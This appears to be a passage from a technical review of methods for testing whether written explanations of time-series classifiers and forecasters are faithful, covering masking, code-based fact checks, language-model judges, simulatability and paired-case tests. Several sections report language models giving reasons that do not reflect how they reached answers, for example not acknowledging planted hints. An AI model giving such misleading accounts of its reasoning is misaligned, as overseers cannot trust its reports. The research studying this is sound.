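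The extra training helped more on the boiler data. When Zheng and colleagues masked the unimportant points for the recurrent network, agreement with the correct ranking (1 is perfect) was 0.86 for F-Fidelity, 0.53 for the simpler method and 0.22 for plain masking. These experiments show that F-Fidelity can detect added noise, but not that the original attributions were right.

F-Fidelity also takes less time than ROAR to compare several attribution methods, because it trains one copy of the network instead of a new network for each method. In an image experiment with two attribution methods, F-Fidelity took 4,026 seconds and ROAR took 7,378.

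The main drawback of F-Fidelity is that it tests the copy rather than the network that made the decision. On unmasked boiler recordings, the convolutional network's accuracy rose from 82.2 to 86.4 per cent after the extra training, so the copy must have classified at least 4 per cent of the recordings differently. In an image experiment, heavier masking during training made the copy more robust but reduced its agreement with the original. The training also doesn't always make the copy robust. With 10 per cent of the boiler values masked, the convolutional copy lost 22.5 points of accuracy, compared with 24.3 for the original network.

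### The words that masking leaves untested

Masking gives the same result for every explanation that names the same location. "Temperature peaked at step 31" and "temperature dropped at step 31" lead to the same mask, so if masking flips the prediction, both explanations get high confidence.

Checking the recorded numbers would rule out the false description, but a true one may still give the wrong reason, as with the valley in TSXplain's torque text. Replacing the 6 with a 1 removes the peak, the high value and the sudden rise together, so a flip in the decision wouldn't show which of them mattered. To test the word "peaked", someone would have to change the shape while keeping the height, for example by raising the neighbouring readings to 6. If the network still raised the alarm, it would not have needed a sharp peak.

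Chung, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Time is Not Enough*, built artificial data in which location alone can't explain the class. Series in the first class oscillate slowly during the first 16 steps and quickly during the last 16. Series in the second class do the reverse. The same stretches matter in both classes, so masking them can't distinguish "slow at the start" from "fast at the start".

One method converts the signal into frequencies, removes one frequency band from one stretch and converts the result back. The other oscillations in that stretch stay intact, so the method can test the word "slow" in an explanation separately from the words "at the start". On nine public data sets, removing the most important band from one stretch lowered the probability of the class by 0.154 on average, compared with 0.147 for setting a whole stretch to zero. These figures come from the best version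 of the method, and the difference is well within the variation between classifiers, so the two changes had about the same effect. Because removing one band leaves more of the signal in place, this result supports a more specific explanation.

GRAIL can also test some descriptive words, because it changes features as well as whole regions. In an appendix, Menadjiev and colleagues show how a program could turn GRAIL's scores into a sentence. For one abnormal heartbeat, the sentence names the "elevated baseline/ST level" of the QRS complex as the strongest influence, contributing 4.16 of the region's total of 5.70. The word "elevated" has some support, since GRAIL varied the level itself. Testing a phrase such as "slow recovery" would require a generator that could vary the speed of the recovery while keeping the other features fixed.

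## Tests that check the text against the signal

Tests of factual accuracy compare the text with the signal alone, without running the classifier. Unlike masking, they can show whether a text is right to call the reading at step 31 a peak. They work for any text about a time series, and most of the research on them covers descriptions, answers to questions and explanations of forecasts rather than explanations of classifier decisions.

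### Checking claims with code

In *Towards Interpretable Time Series Foundation Models*, Boileau, Helluy and colleagues (2025) checked descriptions of 200 artificial series. Pixtral Large, a language model that also reads images, wrote one sentence about the trend, one about the noise, and one about where the highest and lowest points lay. Working from the numbers, a program smoothed each series to find the trend, measured the noise by the variance, and located the highest and lowest points exactly. It put the results into fixed reference sentences, and a smaller language model compared these with Pixtral's.

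The two sets agreed for 93 per cent of the trend sentences and 95 per cent of the noise sentences. The few disagreements were mostly matters of judgement, since someone could reasonably describe a wildly fluctuating series as "increasing" or as having no clear trend. Of the sentences about extremes, 5 per cent contradicted the computed positions, and Boileau and colleagues replaced the ones that were actually wrong.

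They then trained two much smaller models on these texts and tested them on only 20 series. The larger model's descriptions scored 0.98 against Pixtral's on a standard measure of relatedness, but its sentences about noise scored only 0.75 for agreement with Pixtral's. Texts that make opposite claims can still score as almost identical, because "increasing" and "decreasing" occur in the same kinds of sentence.

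Code can check the claims in free text only after a person or a model has extracted them. *CaTS-Bench* (Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract any mean, maximum or minimum stated in a text, and code to compare it with the true value, allowing an error of 5 per cent. GPT-4o gave the correct mean 92 per cent of the time and the correct maximum and minimum more than 99 per cent of the time. QwenVL, a smaller model, got 50 per cent of the means right, but 98.5 per cent when it wrote programs to do the arithmetic. Its word overlap with human-edited descriptions, a traditional measure of text quality, was 0.060 both with and without the programs.

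This check penalises wrong numbers but not missing ones, so a text that gives only the maximum can get a perfect score. *TimeThink* (2026) extracts the trend, seasonality, noise and local events from each description and calculates both precision and recall, so it also counts omissions. The 5 per cent tolerance is also too strict near zero. If the true mean is 0.001 and the text gives 0.002, the error is 100 per cent, even though the difference is too small to matter to an engineer.

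How much code can verify depends on the claim:

| Claim | What a check requires |
|---|---|
| Temperature was 6 at step 31 | The recording |
| Temperature peaked at step 31 | The recording and a definition of a peak |
| Temperature was unusually high | Recordings of normal runs for comparison |
| The peak led to the alarm | Experiments on the classifier |
| The machine is overheating | A measurement of the machine itself |

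Vague wording also makes claims hard to check. A program can't test "temperature rose recently" until someone decides which time steps count as recent. *TSVer* (2025), a collection of real-world claims with time-series evidence, leaves out claims that a simple look-up or sum would settle. For the remaining claims, finding the relevant period is particularly hard.

### Language models as judges

A language model can interpret vague wording, so researchers have tried giving it the series and the text and asking whether they match. *TSQueryBench* (Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 synthetic series of 100 to 500 steps. The series are divided equally among ten types of question, which cover features such as a sudden spike, a shift in the mean or a change in volatility. The "explanations" are answers to these questions, and no classifier is involved.

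Each series comes with a correct, a partly correct and an incorrect explanation. In one series, the reading jumps from 16.17 at step 34 to 89.20 at step 35. The correct text reports an anomaly at step 35, with an increase of 451.51 per cent and a value 4.02 standard deviations from the mean. The partly correct text gives the same step but changes the figures to 470.4 per cent and 3.45 standard deviations, because a program altered each number by a random amount of up to 15 per cent. The incorrect text states that there is no significant anomaly and that the largest deviation is around step 40.

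The models wrote their own explanations, picked the best of the three, and labelled single explanations as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

| Model | Writing | Picking the best of three | Labelling one alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
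| Qwen 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The results don't support Sivalingam and colleagues' conclusion that the models, which often fail to write correct explanations, still judge them reliably. Guessing would score about 0.33 in both judging tasks. When labelling single explanations, Llama scored below that and Haiku barely above it. Even Qwen, the best judge, got 28 per cent of the labels wrong.

The comparison with writing is also uneven, because a model can guess the best of three texts but is unlikely to write a correct one by luck. If a model knows the answer for a share k of the series and guesses for the rest, its accuracy at picking is k + (1 − k)/3. Haiku's picking accuracy of 0.41 then corresponds to a k of 0.12, well below its writing score of 0.31. On the series with a single spike, four of the six models wrote a correct explanation more often than they picked one. Gemma 4 scored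 0.98 at writing and 0.50 at picking, which contradicts the claim that picking was better for every type of question.

Some of the models' success at picking the right text may come from style. The incorrect texts are wordy and hedged, while the other two kinds follow short, confident templates. A model that rejected the hedged text and guessed between the others would score 0.50 without using the series, and three of the six models scored between 0.41 and 0.56. Rerunning the test without the series would show how well models can do from the wording alone, but Sivalingam and colleagues report no such control.

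The labels have weaknesses too. About a third of the random changes are smaller than 5 per cent, so the *CaTS-Bench* check would count those numbers as correct. The writing scores depend on one annotator and partly on format. For questions about a shift in the mean, Qwen scored 0.88 and no other model exceeded 0.08. Sivalingam and colleagues link this gap to how the models structured their answers. The true difference between writing and judging could therefore be larger or smaller than the table shows.

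Most of these models are small or old, and a stronger judge has since done much better on a related task. *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to check the written reasoning of two systems that answer questions about time series. The model split each text into single claims and labelled each claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify from the series. A person checked 240 of the claims without seeing the model's labels and agreed with the model on 95.8 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

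This result can't be compared directly with *TSQueryBench*, because labelling one claim is easier than grading a whole explanation, and again only one person did the checking. But given this result, the poor scores of Llama and Haiku are a bad guide to what current models can do. Code is still the safer choice for anything it can compute. When Sivalingam and colleagues asked their six models to list all the anomalies in a series, the best model listed the right number in only 45 of 100 series.

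GPT-5.6 Sol rated 49.4 per cent of one system's claims as supported and 50.1 per cent of the other's. Only 2.1 and 11.2 per cent of whole texts, respectively, met a strict standard for factual grounding. Rates this low are roughly what one would expect, since a text with five independent claims, each with an even chance of being right, would be entirely right about 3 per cent of the time.

A text can also draw a wrong conclusion from correct numbers. One text correctly gave the ranges of two series as 14 and 7.29, then concluded that the second was larger. Chen and colleagues therefore had the judge check separately whether the reasoning followed from the stated facts, and it did in only 27 and 34 per cent of the texts. The judge agreed with the human less often on this question, on 89 of 100 texts.

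A judge as good as GPT-5.6 Sol could screen explanations before anyone reads them, but only for false claims about the signal.

### Scores for the quality of the text

Other studies ask a language model to rate the whole text for qualities such as clarity or helpfulness. Mundhra, Sato dos Santos and Benedikt (2026), in *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series*, scored explanations of financial and freight-price forecasts for readability, consistency and persuasiveness (a form of plausibility, not faithfulness). The generated texts came close to those of human analysts.

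A comparison in *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) shows how little one can learn about faithfulness from such scores. The researchers forecast the weekly electricity consumption of one French household with four models: XGBoost, a random forest, a neural network and SARIMAX, a classical statistical model with readable coefficients. GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 then explained the forecasts under eight prompting strategies. The prompts included SHAP scores, LIME scores or no attribution for the first three models, and no attribution for SARIMAX. The study covered three test weeks and produced 660 texts.

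GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 rated each text from 1 to 5 on four scales. The averages below leave out SARIMAX.

| Attribution in the prompt | Accuracy | Relevance to lay readers | Relevance to experts | Help in judging the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 |
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Only the differences in relevance to experts were statistically significant, and they were small. Every prompt asked the language model to explain why the forecasting model had produced its forecast. Without an attribution, the language model had the forecast, the inputs and some overall error figures, but nothing that showed which inputs had mattered. It had to infer plausible reasons from general knowledge, yet the judges gave explanations written with and without an attribution nearly the same ratings for accuracy.

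The scoring instructions explain why. Lukassen and colleagues describe accuracy as faithfulness to the attribution scores provided, but they told the judges to assess only the information in the prompt and not to penalise a text for omitting anything the prompt lacked. If the prompt has no attribution scores, an invented reason can't contradict them. As with Pourghasem's ratings, a text can also score well by correctly repeating a wrong attribution. The study shows that this score can't be used to check whether a text gives the right reasons, but it doesn't show that attributions are useless.

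In one published example, XGBoost forecast 175.44 kilowatt-hours, 23.44 above the baseline of 152, but the five SHAP scores listed in the prompt add up to only 5.35. SHAP scores should account for the whole difference, so the four inputs missing from the list must have contributed about 18 together. That is more than the 12 from last week's consumption, which the generated explanation calls the main driver. The explanation reports the listed scores correctly but doesn't mention the gap. It also suggests that autumn weather may reduce the need for heating or cooling, although the prompt contained no weather data.

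The SARIMAX results are a second reason for caution. The prompts included the fitted coefficients, which gave the language models direct information about how the forecasts were produced. Yet without attributions, the SARIMAX explanations had the lowest average score of the four forecasting models, 4.10 against 4.39 for XGBoost. Coefficients are hard to put into everyday language, and the scales reward readable text.

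The choice of language model affected the scores far more than whether attributions were included. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.66, GPT-4o 4.29 and Llama 3.90, whereas the averages with and without attributions differed by only 0.04. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the judges, and the other judge was closely related to GPT-4o, so Llama may have scored lower partly because the judges gave higher scores to text in their own style. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not collect human ratings or test whether the texts improve decisions.

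### Predicting a forecast from its explanation

A more demanding test is whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. *XForecast* (Aksu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces two such tests for forecasting. In the first, called direct simulatability, a reader receives the past values and the explanation, then predicts the model's forecast. The closer the prediction is to the forecast, the better the explanation scores. GPT-4 stood in for the human reader.

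When a test has readers predict a model's output from an explanation, the explanation can give away the answer. If it describes the forecast as "levelling off", a reader can draw a flat line without learning why the model produced one. The problem would be worse for a classifier, because an explanation that begins "the classifier raised the alarm" already states the output.

The second test, synthetic simulatability, therefore uses new series. GPT-4 reads the explanation and writes a program that generates a series to match it. The forecasting model then predicts how the new series continues, and a reader makes the same prediction using the original explanation. This is a form of forward simulation, which tests whether a reader can predict a model's output on new cases.

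Aksu and colleagues included a control in which the same procedure explained a random forecast instead of the real one. On tourism data with DeepAR, a neural forecasting model, the reader's error in the direct test was 0.455 with no explanation, 0.341 with an explanation of a random forecast and 0.291 with an explanation of the real one. Explaining a random forecast therefore produced about 70 per cent of the improvement, probably because the texts also describe trends and cycles in the past values. In the synthetic test with another model, Moirai, the corresponding errors were 0.653, 0.388 and 0.387, so explaining the real forecast instead of a random one made almost no difference.

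The researchers also compared the two measures with human results, using 20 examples on which the measures agreed. Explanations that the measures rated as useful improved participants' hand-drawn forecasts by 5 per cent, and the others made them 11 per cent worse. Cohen's kappa between the measures and the human results was 0.42 for the forecasts and 0.58 for participants' direct ratings of usefulness. Agreement might be lower on examples where the two measures conflict.

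Unlike a fact check, these tests involve the model's behaviour. But the program generates the new series from the explanation, so they tend to contain the patterns the explanation mentions and may never include a case that would expose a wrong reason. The explanations in *XForecast* are also based only on the past values and the forecast, not on how the forecasting model worked, so a correct account of the model's reasons would be partly luck.

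### A true description with the wrong reason

Suppose the temperature in the machine example is 1 at every step except step 31, where it is 6. The 50 readings have a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.7. An explanation reads: "The classifier raised the alarm because temperature reached 6 at step 31, seven standard deviations above its mean." Code would confirm the value, the step and the distance, since (6 − 1.1) / 0.7 = 7. A good language-model judge would label these claims supported, and the sentence is clear enough to score well for quality.

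All of those checks would still pass if the classifier had actually responded to a small dip in torque. The synthetic test, adapted for classifiers, would probably catch the error. The generated series would contain temperature peaks but no torque dips, so the classifier would not raise the alarm the reader expected.

Suppose instead the classifier responds only to rapid falls in temperature, such as the fall from 6 to 1 just after step 31. A brief peak always ends in a rapid fall, so every series generated from the sentence would set off the alarm, as the reader predicted. The sentence would pass this test too, even though the reason it gives, the height of the peak, plays no part in the decision. The classifier would raise no alarm if temperature climbed to 6 and stayed there, but it would raise one if temperature dropped suddenly from 1 to −4.

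## When the language model makes the prediction itself

A language model can also classify the signal itself and explain its choice, which makes the text a self-explanation. This avoids the errors that a separate attribution step could introduce, but it also leaves no separate record of the decision to check the explanation against.

### From sensor data to a stated reason

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMe2e, a system that uses GPT-4o to recognise household activities. Sensors on doors, chairs and appliances produce events, which a program converts into states with start and end times, such as "the stove is on" from 9:31:22 to 9:31:38. GPT-4o receives the states from a window of 16 or 60 seconds, along with a description of the home and a list of possible activities. It reasons step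 by step, names an activity and writes an explanation that begins "I predicted the activity [activity] mainly because the subject".

LLMe2e needs no training data. On one data set its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.80, against 0.86 for a trained neural network. In two other homes it scored 0.97 and 0.75, against the network's 0.96 and 0.72. It did badly on activities that are hard to tell apart by common sense. It scored 0.23 for setting the table, against 0.60 for the network, partly because it often confused this with clearing the table or preparing food.

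A wrong prediction can come with a sensible reason. In one window, someone was preparing a hot meal, but LLMe2e predicted watching TV and gave the reason that the person was sitting in the living room with the TV on and moving their hands. The neural network predicted taking medicines for the same window. Fiori and colleagues had GPT-4o explain that prediction, and it wrote that a TV often indicates a relaxed environment where someone might take medicines.

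Fiori and colleagues found that LLMe2e's explanations of wrong predictions were shorter and less convincing than those written for the network. They attribute this to LLMe2e being aware of the whole classification process. A simpler explanation is that LLMe2e picks an activity that fits the events, while a model explaining another model's decision has to justify whatever label it receives. In a survey of 247 people, both kinds of GPT-4o text scored higher than the network's template sentences. The survey included only correct predictions, so it can't show whether people would have believed the reason about the medicines.

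*Grounding Time Series in Language* (Chen, 2025) gives the language model statistics about the signal, expressed in words. Without further training, the model reached competitive accuracy on 23 single-channel data sets from medicine, sensors and human activity, and also wrote expert-style justifications. These justifications can refer only to what the statistics capture. In the machine example, the peak at step 31 barely raises the mean temperature, so a summary that gave only the mean would hide it.

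A third approach converts the readings into lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside words. In *SensorLLM*, Li, Deldari and colleagues (2024) first trained such a system to describe trends in motion data, using template sentences as examples. They then added a layer that classifies the activity from the language model's final internal state, without generating text. A description such as "a downward trend for 1.2 seconds" is therefore a claim about the signal and does not explain why SensorLLM chose a class.

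Training on descriptions helped the classifier. On phone recordings of daily activities, Li and colleagues report an F1 score of 91.2 per cent with the description stage and 82.0 per cent without it. But this improvement doesn't show that any particular description was the reason for a decision. *OpenTSLM* (2025) presents a system that gives reasons for its own answers. According to *Toward Reasoning-Centric Time-Series Analysis* (2025), the model analyses an electrocardiogram and writes a chain of reasoning from the shape of the trace and the patient's background to a diagnosis.

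### TimeXL, a hybrid

*Explainable Multi-modal Time Series Prediction with LLM-in-the-Loop* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TimeXL, a system that combines a language model with an encoder based on typical examples. For example, TimeXL uses the last 24 hours of weather readings and a written summary of them to predict whether it will rain in New York in the next 24 hours.

The encoder is a neural network that turns each stretch of the series, and each stretch of the text, into a list of numbers z. It compares these with prototypes p, which are stretches from the training data:

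similarity = exp(−‖p − z‖²)

The result is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for a poor one. For each prototype, the encoder keeps the score of the best match, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the products for each class. A list of these matches and weights is a faithful account of the encoder's last step, but it doesn't show why the network treats two stretches as similar.

The language model receives the written summary and the best-matching text examples, but not the readings, and makes its own prediction. TimeXL then averages the two predictions:

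ŷ = α · ŷ<sub>encoder</sub> + (1 − α) · ŷ<sub>language model</sub>

Suppose α is 0.6, the encoder gives rain a probability of 0.4 and the language model answers "rain", which counts as 1. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64, so TimeXL forecasts rain even though the encoder's examples pointed to dry weather. Neither the matching examples nor the language model's reasons would fully explain this forecast. On the weather data, the combined forecasts had an F1 score of 0.696, compared with 0.674 for the encoder alone and 0.667 for the language model alone.

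Two more language models edit the summaries. One compares predictions with actual outcomes during training and writes advice, and the other rewrites each summary to follow that advice. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the original summary led to a wrong forecast of no rain, and a rewritten summary that put more weight on humidity and wind led to the correct forecast. If an explanation then cites humidity, that emphasis comes partly from the editing.

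| System | What the language model receives | What chooses the class | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMe2e | Sensor states with times | The language model | A sentence about the events |
| Chen's method | Statistics in words | The language model | An expert-style justification |
| SensorLLM | Encoded readings | A layer added to the language model | Descriptions of trends, but no reason |
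| TimeXL | A written summary and similar examples | An average of the encoder and the language model | Matching examples from series and text |

### Why a self-explanation is not a readout

A language model calculates each word from internal states, thousands of numbers that don't appear in the text. Once LLMe2e has chosen "eating", it writes its explanation as a likely continuation of the text, and "seated in the dining room" is likely whether or not the chair sensor determined the choice. The prompt asks for the information that led to the prediction, but this doesn't give GPT-4o access to its earlier calculations. The final sentence can't have influenced the label because it comes afterward. The step-by-step reasoning comes before the label and may or may not have influenced it.

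*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) collects evidence that a model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. When researchers added a suggested answer to a question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it only about 25 and 39 per cent of the time, respectively, although models often gave a different answer without the hint. In other cases, a model made an error in its written steps and still reached the right answer, so some of the computation must have happened outside the text. These were general reasoning questions and the models are now old, but nothing about sensor data would prevent the same mismatch.

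Evidence from time-series classification is weaker. In *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification*, Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to classify series from six data sets. The average F1 scores were between 0.15 and 0.26, below the 0.30 expected from random guessing. Simple classifiers, or probes, trained on the models' internal states scored between 0.61 and 0.67, so those states contained information about the class that the models' answers didn't reflect. However, probes on a model with random internal settings scored 0.58, so most of the improvement came from training the probes on labelled examples. The probes also don't show which information the language model used.

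Good reasoning isn't proof of faithfulness either. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes flawed reasoning that a model followed from sound steps that played no part in its answer. According to *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), even full consistency isn't enough to distinguish genuine step-by-step reasoning from a justification after the fact. In the study's definition, a model that uses its written step should give an answer that follows that step even when the original input changes, while a model that skips the step answers from the input alone. Someone could test this in the machine example by replacing "temperature peaked" with "temperature stayed flat" in the model's reasoning and letting the model continue to an answer.

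### Changing the input instead of masking it

Masking works poorly when the input is text. If the prompt gives a maximum temperature of 6, deleting the line leaves a gap that the model may fill using the other figures. Replacing the 6 with a zero creates a new measurement, which may contradict the mean and standard deviation on the next line. Deleting "the stove is on" from a smart-home prompt doesn't hide the stove's state, because the model will treat the stove as off.

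A controlled change produces a second realistic case that differs in one relevant respect, with all the dependent figures recalculated. The tester gives the model each case separately and compares its answers and explanations. Fiori and colleagues report a case that would suit this test. LLMe2e went through eleven observations from a six-minute window, including movement near a desk, and chose a kitchen activity, citing movement near the fridge and stove. The person was actually working. If those two observations determined the answer, the answer should change in an otherwise similar window without them.

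### The paired cases in TimeLitmus

*TimeLitmus* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on ten language models. The models predict the response to an event, rather than classify a finished recording, and explain each prediction. In Finance, a model receives a company's recent share prices and a news item, then predicts a strong or weak move up or down. In Traffic, it receives almost an hour of speed, flow and road-occupancy readings and a report of an incident, then predicts minimal, moderate or severe disruption.

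The test contains 546 controlled pairs of cases. The two cases differ only in the series in 436 pairs and only in the event in the other 110. The correct answers come from rules based on earlier research. For example, good earnings news should produce a strong rise if the price has been stable but a weak one if it has already climbed. The correct answer always differs between the two cases, and the models aren't told that the cases form a pair.

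For pair i, C<sub>i</sub> is 1 if either explanation mentions the factor that changed, and 0 otherwise. B<sub>i</sub> is 1 if both predictions are correct. With N pairs, the two measures are:

Citation rate = Σ C<sub>i</sub> / N

Claim-supported dependence rate = Σ C<sub>i</sub>B<sub>i</sub> / Σ C<sub>i</sub>

Suppose a model explains its predictions for 100 pairs of traffic series that differ in their recent fall in speed. Its explanations mention speed for 95 of the pairs, a citation rate of 95 per cent. Both predictions are correct in 19 of those 95, so the claim-supported dependence rate (support) is 19/95 = 20 per cent.

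The real results for series changes in Traffic are similar. Eight of the ten models cited the changed factor in more than 90 per cent of pairs, but support never exceeded 21.6 per cent. Gong and colleagues conclude that mentioning a factor doesn't ensure that the prediction depends on it.

### What a failed pair shows

That conclusion is reasonable, but low support doesn't show that the explanations were unfaithful, because a pair also fails when the model uses the factor but gets an answer wrong. Suppose the correct answers are "moderate" and then "severe", and the model predicts "minimal" and then "moderate". Its prediction rose as the traffic slowed, as an explanation based on speed would imply, but the pair counts as unsupported.

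The 95 pairs in the invented example might break down as follows.

| What happened to the prediction | Pairs | Counts as support? |
|---|---|---|
| Both predictions were correct | 19 | yes |
| It moved in the right direction, but at least one was wrong | 30 | no |
| It moved in the wrong direction | 8 | no |
| It stayed the same | 38 | no |

The prediction changed in 57 of the 95 pairs (60 per cent), although support is only 20 per cent. The model may also have used speed in the other 38 pairs, since the change could have shifted its probabilities without altering the top answer.

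When a model cites the factor in nearly every pair, support almost equals its accuracy on pairs, as the published Traffic results for series changes show.

| Model | Citation rate | Support | Both correct, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.9% | 21.6% | 21.3% |
| Qwen-Plus | 98.5% | 17.2% | 16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.3% | 9.2% | 8.8% |
| GLM-5 | 100.0% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
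| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.2% | 13.5% | 20.6% |

For the first five models, the explanations barely affect the support figure. Random guessing among the three answers would get both right in one pair out of nine, or 11 per cent, so several models were bad at the task. Qwen3.5-4B allows a more useful comparison because it often left the factor out. It got both answers right in 5 of the 37 pairs where it mentioned the factor (14 per cent) and 23 of the 99 where it didn't (23 per cent). Mentioning the factor did not go with better use of it, though a difference of this size could be due to chance.

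GLM-5's average accuracy on single cases was 40.8 per cent, and the product of its accuracies on the first and second cases was 3.9 per cent. It was therefore right about 76 per cent of the time on one side of the pairs and 5 per cent on the other. It may have failed because it ignored the traffic readings and favoured one answer, or because it used the readings but drew the line between "moderate" and "severe" in a different place from the rules, which the prompt doesn't contain.

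Another test in TimeLitmus makes the second possibility credible. When given two traffic histories side by side, the models correctly identified how the expected disruption would change in 70 to 88 per cent of cases. This means they mostly took the readings into account and interpreted their direction correctly. Choosing the right category for a single case is harder because it requires estimating the level of disruption, which a comparison does not.

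Finance gives stronger evidence that predictions didn't follow the series. Gong and colleagues compare the share of fully correct pairs with the share they would expect if success on the two cases were independent:

Δ = share of pairs with both correct − (accuracy on first cases × accuracy on second cases)

Suppose a model always predicts "strong upward" and this is right for half of the first cases and half of the second. Because the correct answer always changes within a pair, the model gets no pair fully right. Independence would give 25 per cent of pairs fully correct, so Δ is −25 points. For series changes in Finance, Δ was negative for all ten models, between −6.3 and −16.4 points. In Traffic it was between −4.5 and 2.0. The Finance models also mentioned the changed factor in only 11 to 55 per cent of pairs, so omitting the price history may often have been accurate.

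When the event was changed, GPT-5.4 always mentioned the changed factor, but its support was 5.0 per cent in Finance and 63.3 per cent in Traffic. In one published pair, another model, MiniMax-M3, received the same falling share price, first with an analyst's downgrade and then with an upgrade. Its explanations correctly called the downgrade negative and the upgrade positive, but it predicted a strong fall both times. The second explanation was wrong if it gave the upgrade as the reason for the fall, but it could have been faithful if it mentioned the upgrade as good news that the falling price outweighed. The measure does not distinguish between these two cases.

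Even a fully correct pair isn't conclusive. In Finance, changing the series means replacing the whole price history with another, so the prediction may respond to a difference that the explanation doesn't mention.

### People and fine-tuned models

Three people who had not helped build the test each answered 200 of its questions. The table compares their average score with that of each column's best language model on the same questions.

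| | Single natural cases | Series-change pairs | Hard natural pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: people | 71.7% | 53.3% | 36.7% |
| Finance: best model | 55.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Traffic: people | 70.0% | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Traffic: best model | 45.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |

People did better throughout, so the inputs contain usable information that the models missed. The percentages suggest only about 20 pairs of each kind in each domain, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The study didn't score people's explanations, so the comparison covers only accuracy. If people had mentioned the changed factor in every traffic pair, their support would have been 46.7 per cent, but few would take this to mean that people misreport their reasons more than half the time.

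Gong and colleagues also fine-tuned two small Qwen models, training them further on 3,000 ordinary single cases with correct answers, relevant factors and short reasons. The clearest gains, though small, were in naming the right evidence. In Finance, the share of required factors that the smaller model named rose from 50.6 to 52.0 per cent. But its share of fully correct series-change pairs fell from 9.3 to 6.7 per cent, and the larger model's accuracy on single cases fell from 40.3 to 36.1 per cent. Neither model improved consistently on pairs. Training on good reasons therefore made the explanations look slightly better without making the predictions follow them more reliably.

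The researchers then masked parts of the input and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed. For the smaller model in Finance, the effect of the event text on the log of that probability rose from 0.07 to 0.29 after fine-tuning. The models' confidence became more sensitive to the evidence, but their accuracy on pairs did not improve.

One result from this analysis supports the objection to the support measure. Before fine-tuning, masking the latest traffic readings made the correct answer about 19 per cent more likely for the larger model in a typical controlled case. Unless this was an artefact of the masking, the model was using those readings and they were making the correct answer less likely. An explanation that cited them would have been faithful, but it would have scored lower on the support measure because the prediction was wrong.

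### Predicting the model's own answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid this confusion by using forward simulation, as Aksu and colleagues did for forecasts. The reader, another language model, receives one case, the first model's answer and a similar second case. It predicts the first model's next answer, right or wrong, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

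Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the reader's accuracy from 70 to 76 per cent, the gain is 0.06/0.30 = 20 per cent of the possible improvement. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. The second case in each pair was a real record that differed from the first in at most two features. The gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Self-explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's account of its decision contains some information that an outsider can't supply.

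Some explanations were still badly misleading. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five readers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

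Mayne and colleagues used tables of facts rather than time series, but the same test would work on the traffic pairs. A model that answered "minimal" and then "moderate", when the rules required "moderate" and then "severe", would get credit if its explanation had made that change predictable.

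## Confidence signals for individual explanations

An operator usually has one alarm and one explanation, and a method's average score doesn't show whether that explanation is wrong. A confidence signal is a score or label that indicates how much to rely on a particular explanation. A simple example is the "high" or "low" that Munir and colleagues print after each TSXplain text, based on the flip check.

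### Confidence in the class and in the explanation

A classifier's probability estimates how likely the predicted class is to be correct. If its probabilities are accurate, about 94 of every 100 alarms with a probability of 0.94 are right. The probability does not measure whether the accompanying explanation names the right reason.

On the Spike data, the transformer classified 99.5 per cent of the test series correctly, yet DynaMask's attributions were barely better than chance at locating the decisive spikes. Explanations written from those attributions would have given wrong reasons for decisions that were nearly always right. Conversely, suppose the classifier in the machine example gives "anomalous" a probability of only 0.55, and flattening the temperature peak lowers it to 0.05, while flattening any other stretch changes nothing. There is then good evidence that the peak drove the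 output, but the alarm itself is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, tested whether a classifier's confidence in its chosen class indicates how good the explanation is. One of their classifiers distinguished sleep from waking using summary features of brain recordings. They counted an explanation as good if it passed tests of faithfulness, stability and plausibility, then ranked the explanations by class confidence. The AUROC was 0.24, where 0.5 is chance, so confident decisions tended to have worse explanations. On data about breast cancer and income, the figures were 0.62 and 0.58, both above chance. High class confidence can therefore accompany either better or worse explanations, and one can't know which without checking.

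Several other signals concern the explanation itself.

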